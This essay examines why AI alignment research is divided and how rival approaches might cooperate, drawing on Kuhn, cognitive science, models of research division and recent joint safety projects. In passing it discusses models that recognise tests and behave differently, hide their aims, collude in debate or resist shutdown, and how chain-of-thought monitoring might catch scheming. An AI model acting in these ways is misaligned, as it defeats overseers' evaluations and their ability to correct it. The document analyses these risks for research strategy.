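The label "pre-paradigmatic" can do harm whether or not it is accurate. The forum discussion *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* includes the worry that people who hear agent foundations described this way will imagine researchers sitting around confused for years and dismiss the work. The label is also a weak basis for funding decisions. One sceptic has pointed out that scholars don't universally accept Kuhn's theory, and that it has no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his book.

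### A success that every camp would accept

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so alignment researchers can't test their ideas on one the way Franklin's rivals could test his explanation of the Leyden jar on a real jar. A success on current models will therefore convince only those who expect its lessons to apply to a superintelligence.

Suppose a team finds a training method that stops every current model from cheating on tests, and other teams confirm the result. Leike, who expects developers to improve their safeguards with each new model, could count this as progress. Soares could accept every measurement and still think the result is weak evidence about a system whose abilities have begun to work far outside its training. Now suppose a theorist proves that an idealised agent of a certain design will never resist being switched off. Someone who trains language models could accept the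 proof but object that nobody knows how to build such an agent. In both cases the camps would agree that the result is correct but disagree about whether it matters, and repeating the experiment or rechecking the proof would not resolve that disagreement.

Correct predictions might help more. Researchers might use a theory to predict, from the training alone, whether the CoinRun agent would pursue the coin or the end of the level. If the theory kept making correct predictions about systems far more capable than those its inventors had studied, each one would be evidence that lessons carry over to such systems. Soares could still object that the sharp left turn had not happened yet. But Kuhn says that the success of a new paradigm is at first "largely a promise", based on a few incomplete examples. Scientists who accept a new paradigm always rely on it for cases that nobody has tested, and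 alignment researchers differ from them mainly in what they could lose if they are wrong.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth compares alignment to building a tall tower. Builders do most of their experiments on metals, beams and columns under controlled conditions, and learn less from putting up tall towers until near the end. This works because they know how the strength of a beam affects the strength of a tower. The alignment camps disagree about how the parts they can test relate to the whole they care about. Wentworth adds that if the deadline were suddenly 18 to 24 months away, it would be time to build something with whatever understanding was available. The value of looking for a paradigm therefore depends on how much time is left, which alignment researchers also dispute.

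### Cognitive science, which stayed divided

Cognitive science is a useful comparison because its founders wanted a single science. It grew more than half a century ago from the idea that cognition is computation. According to *What happened to cognitive science?*, the field was supposed to have one subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories, despite many disagreements over its definition.

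*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether cognitive science had become a single field, using two indicators based on publications and two based on institutions. All four suggested that it had not. Psychology had largely absorbed the research, and there was strikingly little agreement among universities about what cognitive science students should learn.

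The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the paper. Some critics accepted much of the evidence but rejected the standard. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* allows that the account may be accurate, but holds that cognitive science is alive and well and has taken a path its founders did not expect. Gentner (2019) answered the charge that the field has no cohesive theory with the title of her commentary, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, found the verdict premature and did not think the field should resemble physics. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, replied that the field was thriving in both research and teaching. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, thought that it did have a coherent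 subject, namely what minds are, where they come from and how they work.

Núñez and his co-authors were not persuaded by the commentaries. Their reply, *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, distinguishes a multidisciplinary field, where several disciplines study the same thing side by side, from an interdisciplinary one, which joins them into a coherent whole. It argues that cognitive science began as multidisciplinary and never became interdisciplinary.

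Both sides may be right. The critics have a reason to defend the field because they work in it, but they are correct that people can do good research without a common theory. That does not show that the integration the founders wanted ever took place.

The history of cognitive science suggests that institutions alone will not unify alignment research. Cognitive scientists had a journal, a society and degree programmes, but did not arrive at a common theory or even a common curriculum. Kuhn allowed for this by limiting his remark about journals and societies to the period before such things "acquired a prestige of their own". A shared question was not enough either. "How do minds work?" is about as broad as "How can we make AI systems do what people intend?", and researchers can spend whole careers on either without needing one another's results.

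One discipline could also absorb most of alignment research, as happened in cognitive science. Machine learning is the likeliest candidate, since by Arb Research's estimates far more people already adjust models based on their outputs than work on some of the theoretical agendas. The field would then look more unified, but only because the other approaches had shrunk. That would be a loss if the methods of machine learning are not enough, and the camps disagree about whether they are.

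The comparison doesn't hold for decisions that have a deadline. A linguist and a neuroscientist who ignore each other may both miss a discovery, but nobody has to combine their findings by a certain date. Before an AI company releases a model, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough, using whatever the different approaches have found, even if their theories don't fit together.

### Cooperation without a common theory

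In a later chapter, *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn writes that schools with different paradigms are always slightly at cross-purposes. The historian Peter Galison wanted to know how such groups still manage to work together. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of modern physics, he borrowed from anthropology the idea that two peoples can trade goods even if they disagree about what the goods mean, and that they often develop a simplified language to do so. Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting where scientists do something similar.

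One of his examples is the development of radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. Physicists and radio engineers there both worked on waveguides, metal pipes that carry microwaves. The physicists thought in terms of the electromagnetic fields inside the pipe, which were hard to calculate. The engineers only needed to know how each piece of pipe would affect the rest of the equipment. Both groups could use the equivalent circuit, a simple diagram in which familiar electrical components stand in for a piece of waveguide. A physicist could work out the values in the diagram from field theory, and an engineer could use them without knowing the theory.

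Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied cooperation between people who had even less in common. Their 1989 paper *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* is about the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how the environment shapes evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife. The trappers who supplied some of the animals had their own reasons for taking part.

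Star and Griesemer explained the groups' cooperation by what they called boundary objects, which each group can use in its own way but which stay similar enough for all of them to recognise. One was a map of California. Amateur collectors marked trails and campsites on it, while biologists filled the same outline with shaded ecological zones. Grinnell also gave collectors precise instructions for preserving each animal and recording where they had caught it, so a trapper who followed them could supply good evidence for a theory he had never heard of.

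Alignment researchers could use a deliberately misaligned test model in the same way. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, interpretability researchers look for the goal inside the model, and evaluators check whether their tests reveal it. The three groups don't have to agree on how a real model would come to have such a goal. The phrase "scalable oversight" is a much worse boundary object because its users don't agree even roughly on what it covers, whereas the collectors and biologists agreed on California's borders.

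These historical examples make cooperation look easier than it is in alignment. The physicists and engineers could find out whether a radar set detected an aircraft, and a zoologist could examine a dead mouse without the examination affecting the findings. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so an evaluator can pass on an accurate result that is misleading about how the model will act in use. The deliberately misaligned model avoids part of this problem, since its makers know which goal they tried to give it, but researchers then have to ask whether it resembles a model that became misaligned by itself.

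The groups in Galison's trading zone also wanted each other to succeed. Some alignment researchers, by contrast, think that work in other approaches mainly makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer. They might refuse to share results even if every group used the same vocabulary, because they would expect easier exchange to make things worse.

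## When spreading researchers across approaches helps

A field can gain from rival approaches even if their researchers never exchange results, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of this gain, usually with chemistry or medicine in mind. Alignment research meets only some of the conditions under which spreading researchers across approaches helps in these models.

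### Why some people should work on the weaker method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but as a result nobody tries the other method.

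In the simplest version of his model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each added person raises the chance by less than the one before. If N people divide themselves between two methods that can't both succeed, the better method should get N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k) of them, where p₁ is the better method's p and p₂ is the weaker one's. That is half the workforce plus an additional number that grows with the ratio of p₁ to p₂. The weaker method should get some people unless the better method's share comes to N or more.

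Suppose, with made-up numbers, that twenty alignment researchers each choose between two approaches. With n researchers, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−0.2n)) and approach B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−0.2n)). Unlike in Kitcher's version, both may succeed, and the success of one doesn't affect the other. If all twenty choose A, the chance of at least one success is about 58.9%. If 13 choose A and 7 choose B, it rises to about 65.6%, the highest of any split, even though B is half as likely to succeed as A with the same number of researchers.

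The split helps because the last seven people would add little to A. They would raise its chance of success from 55.5% to 58.9%, or 3.4 percentage points. On B, they have a 22.6% chance of success. This only matters in the 44.5% of cases where A fails, but it still adds about 10 points to the chance that at least one approach succeeds.

Kitcher also asked whether researchers would spread out without anyone directing them, and found that ambition could be enough. He supposed that everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize, which gives people a reason to leave a crowded approach for one with fewer rivals. If each successful approach in the example earned a prize for one of its members, 15 people would end up on A and 5 on B. Everyone would then have about a 3.8% chance of a prize, and nobody could improve their chance by moving. The field's chance of success would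 be 65.2%, almost the best possible. This result depends on the prizes being equally attractive. Berg and colleagues suspect that alignment researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because that work brings more prestige. If they are right, too many ambitious researchers will choose the same few approaches.

Some methods make little progress until enough people work on them. A researcher who switches to one alone achieves almost nothing, so everyone may stay with the popular method even when a split would be better. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory directors move a whole group at once. If each method needs at least as many people as the field has, everyone should work on the most promising one. Some of the agendas in Arb Research's review have one full-time researcher or less. They may be worth pursuing alongside larger ones if the first few people matter most, but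 they are probably too small if an agenda needs a critical mass.

### Approaches that fail together

The example so far treats the successes of A and B as independent. Suppose instead that both work only if lessons from current models carry over to far more capable ones, and that the probability of this is 0.5. All the earlier figures are then halved. Putting everyone on A gives about a 29.5% chance of success, and splitting them between A and B gives about 32.8%, so the split now adds only 3.3 points. Even with unlimited researchers on both, the chance would be no higher than 36%.

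Now add an approach C that doesn't need the assumption. It has the same formula as B, and its success is independent of theirs.

| Researchers | All approaches independent | A and B share an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on A | 58.9% | 29.5% |
| 13 on A, 7 on B | 65.6% | 32.8% |
| 13 on A, 7 on C | 65.6% | 44.1% |

When everything is independent, the seven people help equally on B or C. When A and B share the assumption, moving the seven from B to C adds more than 11 percentage points. The best possible split is then 9 on A, 2 on B and 9 on C, which gives about 45.7%. Even if C's chance of success could never exceed 10%, a third of B's limit, the seven would do slightly more good on C than on B (33.2% against 32.8%).

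Agent foundations is the obvious candidate for C, since its researchers want results that hold for any capable system. It also relies on risky assumptions, such as that somebody will be able to build a system to which the results apply, but these differ from the other approaches' assumptions. A funder who rates each area separately will overlook this advantage. For example, a funder who chose areas in the order of O'Brien and colleagues' ranking might fund several kinds of testing and monitoring that would all give misleading results if models learned to recognise tests.

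*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* makes a similar argument about the safeguards on a single AI system. Engineers often combine safeguards so that one may hold when another fails, a strategy called defence in depth. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, they all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

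The paper examines seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) are three of the cheapest techniques, and they share five weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model starts hiding its aims early in training. Six of the seven could also fail if a model draws the wrong lessons from its alignment training and behaves badly in new situations.

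Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Its weaknesses mostly differ from those of debate. According to the paper's table, only one of the seven conditions, learning the wrong lessons from training, defeats both, so the paper recommends research on combining the two approaches. But the pair could also fail if two conditions occurred together. A model that hides its aims might defeat representation engineering, and it would also defeat debate if it colluded with its opponent. Deceptive models would have a reason to collude, so these two conditions may well occur together.

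The paper presents all this as exploratory, and its judgements aren't always consistent. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification (amplification with repeated rounds of training) as free of the risks from deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

A technique with unusual weaknesses is no use if nobody adopts it. The paper's example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. For the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it. It would also need a different kind of training, and nobody knows whether developers could combine that with the usual methods. The paper therefore suggests that governments fund such work. It also says there is value in keeping some methods in reserve, in case models trained in the usual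 way resist being shut down.

### When it helps to hear less

Even a field that starts out with several approaches may drop one too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how this could happen. In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know how good the old drug is, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor tries her preferred drug 1,000 times, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.

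If the new drug gets poor results by chance and every doctor hears about them, they may all go back to the old one. Nobody then tests the new drug, so nobody finds out that it was better. If each doctor hears from only two others, the poor results put off fewer doctors, and the rest keep testing it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. Stubborn doctors protected a group in a similar way, but a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected could fail to agree.

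Zollman illustrated this with peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. For about three decades most researchers blamed stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. According to Zollman, Palmer's mistake did so much damage because so many people read his study and believed it.

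Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) dispute this history in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. They searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers and found only four that mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Researchers seem to have largely abandoned the idea before Palmer published, although the search would have missed any work in other languages. They also point out that when a mistake is widely read, more people have a chance to notice it, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example of too much communication leading a science astray.

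The model's result also depends on the numbers used. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with a much wider range of them. They compared groups in which everyone hears from everyone with rings in which each person hears only from two neighbours. With ten people, the ring's advantage in accuracy was below two percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups and larger batches of evidence also reduced it. With 100 people and the drug success rates Zollman originally used, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

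So sharing fewer results helps only when the community is small, each batch of evidence is small and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. Some parts of alignment research may be like this. But as Rosenstock and colleagues say, it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep exploring the less popular theory, or have everyone require more data before dropping a theory. Either would keep the less popular theory under study while everyone still sees all the results. They also cite a related model in which some participants only want to persuade the others of their own view. In that model, better-connected communities do better. This may matter in alignment research, where many of the results come from companies with products to sell.

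Separation doesn't guarantee variety in any case, since the two interpretability communities ended up training much the same probes.

### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's chemists choose between known methods, but researchers often don't know what methods exist. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) therefore simulated scientists exploring a landscape without a map. Each point on the landscape represents an approach to studying a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Some scientists ignore one another, some ("followers") prefer approaches that others have already tried, and some ("mavericks") avoid those approaches. Mavericks did far better than the rest, and adding a few mavericks also made followers more productive.

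Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced much of this result to programming errors. For example, the scientists who ignored one another were supposed to keep walking on flat ground, but the program made them stand still there 98% of the time. They took an average of 6,075 steps to find both of the landscape's peaks. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope and then climbed it needed only 249, though being able to tell which way was up gave them some advantage. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the value of dividing the work depends on features of the landscape that may be impossible to know.

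Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argued that the original model favours mavericks because of implausible modelling choices, and built a version in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found them sensitive to small changes in the rules the simulated scientists follow. The landscape models are therefore weak evidence about how many mavericks alignment research needs.

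### What the models leave out

In all the examples so far, one success is enough, but alignment may require several approaches to succeed together. If the twenty researchers need both A and B to succeed, and the two are again independent, putting everyone on A gives no chance of success. A split of 13 and 7 gives a 12.6% chance, and an even split gives the best chance, 13.5%. Somebody would also have to combine the results, and none of these models includes that step. In a small case of this kind, Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed both tests and changes to the model's internal activity to reveal misalignment.

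Kitcher assumes that the methods' relative chances stay the same however long researchers have. That is unlikely in alignment, where a new evaluation may take months and a theory of agency may take decades. If a superintelligence is two years away, C's chance may be close to zero however many people work on it. If nobody knows the date, some people should probably work on approaches that could produce results soon and others on approaches that need longer. A deadline also weakens the case for hearing less, because a group that needs 1,977 rounds to agree may run out of time.

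Kitcher's formula also doesn't account for work that damages another approach, such as training a model not to write down suspicious reasoning. Some people think much work on current models speeds up AI in general, which would leave less time for theory. If so, every researcher who joins A lowers C's chance of success, and the best number of researchers for A may be much smaller than 13.

Both Kitcher's calculations and the landscape model assume that researchers agree on the goal. Weisberg and Muldoon think models like Kitcher's suit races with a definite finish, such as the search for the structure of DNA. In his general account, Kitcher allows for different goals by looking for a way to divide researchers that improves everyone's chances by their own standards, but there may not be one. Suppose that A would make chatbots reliable and B would prevent a takeover. For someone who cares only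 about preventing a takeover, the split that gave a 65.6% chance of success above gives only 22.6%. They would prefer to put all twenty people on B, which raises the chance to 29.5%.

Finally, Kitcher assumes that once a method produces an answer, everyone can recognise whether it is right. For theories, he makes what he calls the "very optimistic" assumption that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true. In alignment, a method could pass every test on current models and still fail on a superintelligence. Researchers who believed they had succeeded might then abandon other approaches that they still needed.

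## Proposals for integration and the record of joint projects

After an approach succeeds, someone still has to use the result, and other groups may never hear of it, misread its terms or refuse to accept it as evidence. Most models of divided research leave out this stage. To fix these problems, some people have proposed that alignment researchers share their premises, their tests and reviewers, or only their policy demands. Companies, governments and universities have also started joint projects, which are a better guide than the proposals to what rival groups will do together.

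### Stating premises

*Disagreements about Alignment*, a 2022 forum post, argues that experiments are unlikely to settle disputes about alignment as they usually can when two scientific theories predict different results. The disputes are partly about AGI, and nobody has an AGI to test. The post distinguishes "rowing", making progress within an agenda, from "steering", checking whether the agenda's foundations are sound. According to the post, steering will not happen unless some researchers set out to do it.

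The aim was for researchers to agree on whether a given agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning an AGI. They could still disagree about which agenda was best or most likely to succeed. Even this limited agreement would be hard to reach, since Leike and Soares would probably disagree about any agenda that had succeeded only on current models.

The post draws on Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who studies how the field produces knowledge, to explain why steering differs from ordinary research. Mathematicians rely on proof and scientists test predictions from their models, but alignment researchers use several methods whose reliability nobody has established. Wentworth, for example, works on selection theorems, which describe the kinds of agents that a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Someone could prove many more without asking whether real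 training resembles the idealised environment the theorems assume. An engineer can skip such questions if the finished machine works, but alignment researchers may have to answer them before anyone builds it.

The practical suggestions are modest, starting with researchers writing down what has to be true for their work to help. Nanda had already published a long list of ways interpretability might reduce risk, such as auditing a model for deception. The post proposed that such lists also explain why the audit would still work on an AGI that was trying to hide something. Other people would then challenge the stated assumptions, and would bother the agenda's leaders only if they found a serious flaw.

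Stuart Armstrong had done something similar for plans in which an AI learns people's values by watching them. He argued that behaviour is compatible with any values if we can assume anything about how badly people pursue them. Someone who eats a whole cake may love cake, or may be trying to avoid it and failing. An AI therefore can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, so its designers have to add an assumption about human error. Armstrong was criticising a premise, but he also produced a technical result that others could use.

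The author admitted that steering has drawbacks. Harsh critics might end a promising agenda, especially if everyone defers to the same critic, and a method may be easier to judge after someone has built it. One reader objected that only experienced alignment researchers could do the job well, and that they would be more useful doing direct research. This reader would have focused instead on whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to AGI. If it does, researchers can test their theories in the normal way and don't need to audit the foundations of each agenda.

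The author agreed that this was the key question but thought it might be easier to answer for one agenda at a time. That seems right, because the answer could differ between agendas. A method for reading a model's internal activity might fail when the model starts using new concepts, but a method for limiting which computers a model can access would not depend on its concepts.

Jha and colleagues ask for a different kind of precision, in which researchers separate the social outcome they hope for from the property of the model they are changing. Their example is gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. Someone with this worry might try to make chatbots less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The chatbot would then need better access to facts so that it could contradict people who are wrong.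 Someone else with the same worry might not want a company's chatbot to overrule its users' beliefs, and might build one that never pushes back. Both would describe their goal in the same words, even though they were changing their models in opposite ways.

Jha and colleagues recommend narrower terms for a similar reason. They suggest calling a system preference-aligned if it has something like preferences and these are desirable by some standard. People who fear a takeover could then discuss whether we can learn anything about superintelligence from an experiment on current models, and sceptics could ask whether the model has preferences at all. Neither group would have to argue about the whole idea of alignment each time.

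They also want researchers who study social harm to say where the harm comes from. For example, researchers found racial bias in facial recognition programs from several companies, including IBM, which had tested such software with the New York police. If the harm comes from unrepresentative training data, a more diverse set of photographs may help. If it comes from what the police do with the program, better photographs could increase the harm by making the program more effective.

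Finally, they ask both sides to be open about their differences over method. People who study present harms often dismiss research on AI takeover as speculative. Jha and colleagues answer that the difference is one of degree, because predicting how a recommender system will change society is also speculative, and so, to a lesser extent, is inferring a model's real abilities from its benchmark score.

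Following this advice would take little effort, but there is little evidence that it would bring researchers closer together. The terms "inner alignment" and "backward alignment" were also meant to be precise, but both soon acquired several meanings. Soares and Armstrong came to know each other's premises quite well and still disagreed about whether to start with theory or experiments.

If researchers wrote down the premises of their approaches, the list would be useful even if nobody changed their mind. A funder who wants approaches that won't all fail together has to know what each one assumes, and at present has to guess.

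### Sharing tests, reviewers and methods

Roytburg and Miller want the safety and ethics communities to share benchmarks as well as explain themselves. They write that safety researchers attack a model to find catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit it for hidden bias, and that the two sets of standards hardly overlap. A shared benchmark might require a model both to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, and to treat different groups of people fairly.

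Jha and colleagues call these proposals for unification premature, because evidence that the two communities are insular can't show whether their goals are in tension. (They describe the evidence as a study of citations, though Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers together.)

How strongly this counts against a shared benchmark depends on how the benchmark reports its results. Suppose model A passes 90% of the jailbreak tests and 60% of the fairness tests, while model B passes 70% and 80%. Both average 75%, so anyone who saw only the average would miss the trade-off between them. If the benchmark reports both scores, and A's developers then train it to be fairer, everyone can see whether its resistance to jailbreaks falls. That would measure a trade-off directly, which is the kind of evidence Jha and colleagues say is missing. Roytburg and Miller want their benchmark to force a confrontation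 with trade-offs, but they also want it to treat alignment as "a unified property", which would encourage people to report the average.

The proposed benchmark for jailbreak resistance would do little for researchers who worry about an AI takeover. A model that resists jailbreaks refuses harmful requests from users, but it could still have aims of its own. To address that concern, the benchmark would need tests for hidden goals, and researchers disagree about whether passing such tests would be good evidence that a model has none.

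The two papers make opposite recommendations about reviewers from the same data. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with mixed panels to judge the results. Jha and colleagues want large conferences to give each kind of alignment its own track and reviewers, so that reviewers' expertise matches the work they judge, and they cite the gap that Roytburg and Miller found as support. The gap doesn't show which proposal is better, because two groups may write separately either because each is competent to judge only its own subject or because each has stopped learning from the other.

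The history of probing suggests that reviewers from a single community may miss earlier work. An editor could ask for one reviewer who shares the paper's aims and one from outside its community, without merging the communities or separating them further.

A rule requiring joint authorship would automatically reduce homophily, because every paper at the conference would have authors from both sides. Roytburg and Miller would then need another measure, such as whether either community later used the other's results, to tell whether the rule had done any good.

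They also propose exchanging methods. Ethics researchers call for audits of the algorithms that companies and public bodies use, and interpretability tools from the safety community could help with these audits. Auditors would need to know when a tool is reliable, but they could use it without sharing its makers' fears, much as the radar engineers could use the physicists' diagrams.

In the other direction, Roytburg and Miller suggest participatory design, in which the people a system affects help design it. They think this could settle which human values scalable oversight should serve. It would probably help less than they hope. A panel of citizens might write a better standard for a medical chatbot, but the chatbot's supervisors would still be unable to tell whether an answer too advanced for them met that standard.

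### Policy without a common theory

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less demanding arrangement in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They took the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing why. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered plant for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine. Stix and Maas thought people worried about AI's near-term harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could likewise cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views.

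An open letter in March 2023 called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the moratorium as a sign that both communities oppose unrestrained AI development. But Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose paper on the harms of language models the letter had cited, publicly criticised it. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as systems for marking synthetic content, but objected that it focused on imaginary powerful minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

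The two sides agreed on several measures but could not support the same letter. It justified its demands mostly with one community's reasons, and people who rejected those reasons did not want to endorse them by signing. A list of measures without the arguments might have attracted more of them, though some also disliked the people behind the letter.

An agreement can also leave too much undecided. Both communities might support a law that requires outside evaluation of AI models before release, but an official would then have to choose which tests to order. That official would have to resolve the disagreement that the law's supporters had set aside, while knowing less about it than they did. Such agreements seem to work best when the measure is specific enough to carry out without asking what it is for.

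### What joint projects have achieved

The Singapore Consensus began with a meeting in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and academics from China and the United States. They agreed on a list of research problems under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They paid particular attention to problems where competitors benefit from cooperating.

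The list was easy to agree on partly because nobody had to give anything up. It leaves open which approaches would be enough for a superintelligence, and nobody who agrees to it has to do or fund the work. The 2026 edition added a heading for the resilience of society. People evidently still find making the list worthwhile, but it is unclear whether any laboratory has changed its research because of it.

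The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, is meant to inform governments about the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel. It recommends no specific policies, so its contributors could describe disagreements rather than resolve them, which would have been much harder.

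Roytburg and Miller complain that such international reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. They see the opposite gap in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but few technical methods, and doesn't discuss long-term catastrophe. The report they cited, the January 2025 edition, had a section on bias, so their complaint was not quite fair to it. The complaint better fits the 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer has that section.

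Other projects have used the report. The organisers of the first Singapore meeting, for example, took the 2025 edition as their starting point. Wide use can also spread mistakes, as the episode with risk cases showed.

Rival laboratories have agreed on at least one more specific claim. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* about the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before they answer. The roughly 40 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, several nonprofits and universities. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the paper. It makes three main claims:

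- People or programs can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, and this is useful though imperfect.
- The opportunity is fragile, because changes in how developers train or design models could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading.
- Developers should therefore study what keeps reasoning readable, and take it into account when they decide how to train a model.

Accepting all this does not require a theory of why models misbehave. Readable reasoning is useful both to someone who fears a takeover and wants early evidence of scheming, and to someone who sells a coding assistant and wants to know why it deleted a file. The signatories did not promise to keep their own models' reasoning readable or say how much readability they would give up for better performance. But researchers did take up the second half of the advice, because a specific claim, unlike a list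 of priorities, gave them something to measure. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations that measure how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 about as well aligned as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of whether models invent facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes.

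The companies had agreed to exchange access but not to adopt a common standard for judging the results. Without one, a model that refused most questions could be rated careful because it made few false statements, or useless because it gave few answers. Each company also used tests it had developed with its own models in mind, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared. Neither company had the other's training data or access to the internal activity of the other's models, so neither could tell whether a model behaved well because it was trained well or because it had detected that it was being tested.

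Even so, the exercise led to a public auditing tool. Anthropic had adapted its automated auditing agents, which question a model in many invented situations, to compare models from different companies. In October 2025 it released an open version called Petri, which lets other groups run the same audit without Anthropic's help. The UK AI Security Institute had already used an early copy to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

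Competition limits such cooperation. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the two companies kept this one exchange going while their wider relations got worse, though it depended on Anthropic's consent.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project tries to bring in people who have never worked on alignment. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the first grants had gone to some 60 projects in eight countries.

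The institute divided alignment into open problems for separate disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cognitive science and interpretability. A complexity theorist can work on whether an honest debater with limited computing power can always defend a true answer, while a psychologist studies the mistakes that human judges make. Neither has to read the other's papers, because the institute has already worked out how the two problems relate. This approach leaves integration to the funder rather than the researchers, so it works only if the institute divided the problem correctly. A mistake in the division would affect all the projects.

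The project's threat model also limits its scope. The institute's alignment team is concerned with AI systems that could cause very serious harm while outside human control, so the project excludes most research on bias and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI can fund the same work as a government because they accept this threat model, even if they disagree about other things. It is too soon after the first grants to judge whether the results from different disciplines will fit together.

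### Whether common tasks make methods comparable

Researchers could also compare approaches by trying them on the same tasks. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it scored its automated alignment researchers (AI systems that do alignment research) on ten target failures.

One advantage of a fixed set of failures is that researchers can compare methods without agreeing on why models misbehave. For example, one method might change a model's training data, while another alters the model's internal activity as it runs. If both have to reduce the same failure in the same model, researchers can measure which reduces it more and which does more damage to the model's other abilities.

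The comparison leaves out any approach that doesn't lead to changes in current models. A theorem about idealised agents would score zero on all ten failures, however important it was. If funders began to rely on such scores, they would favour empirical alignment over agent foundations without anyone having argued for that preference.

A list of failures also includes only those that somebody has thought of, while a researcher who fears a treacherous superintelligence worries mostly about failures that nobody has thought of. A better test would keep some failures secret until the methods were finished, then check whether a method that fixed the known failures also fixed the secret ones. Even then, the failures would come from models that people can still examine and correct.

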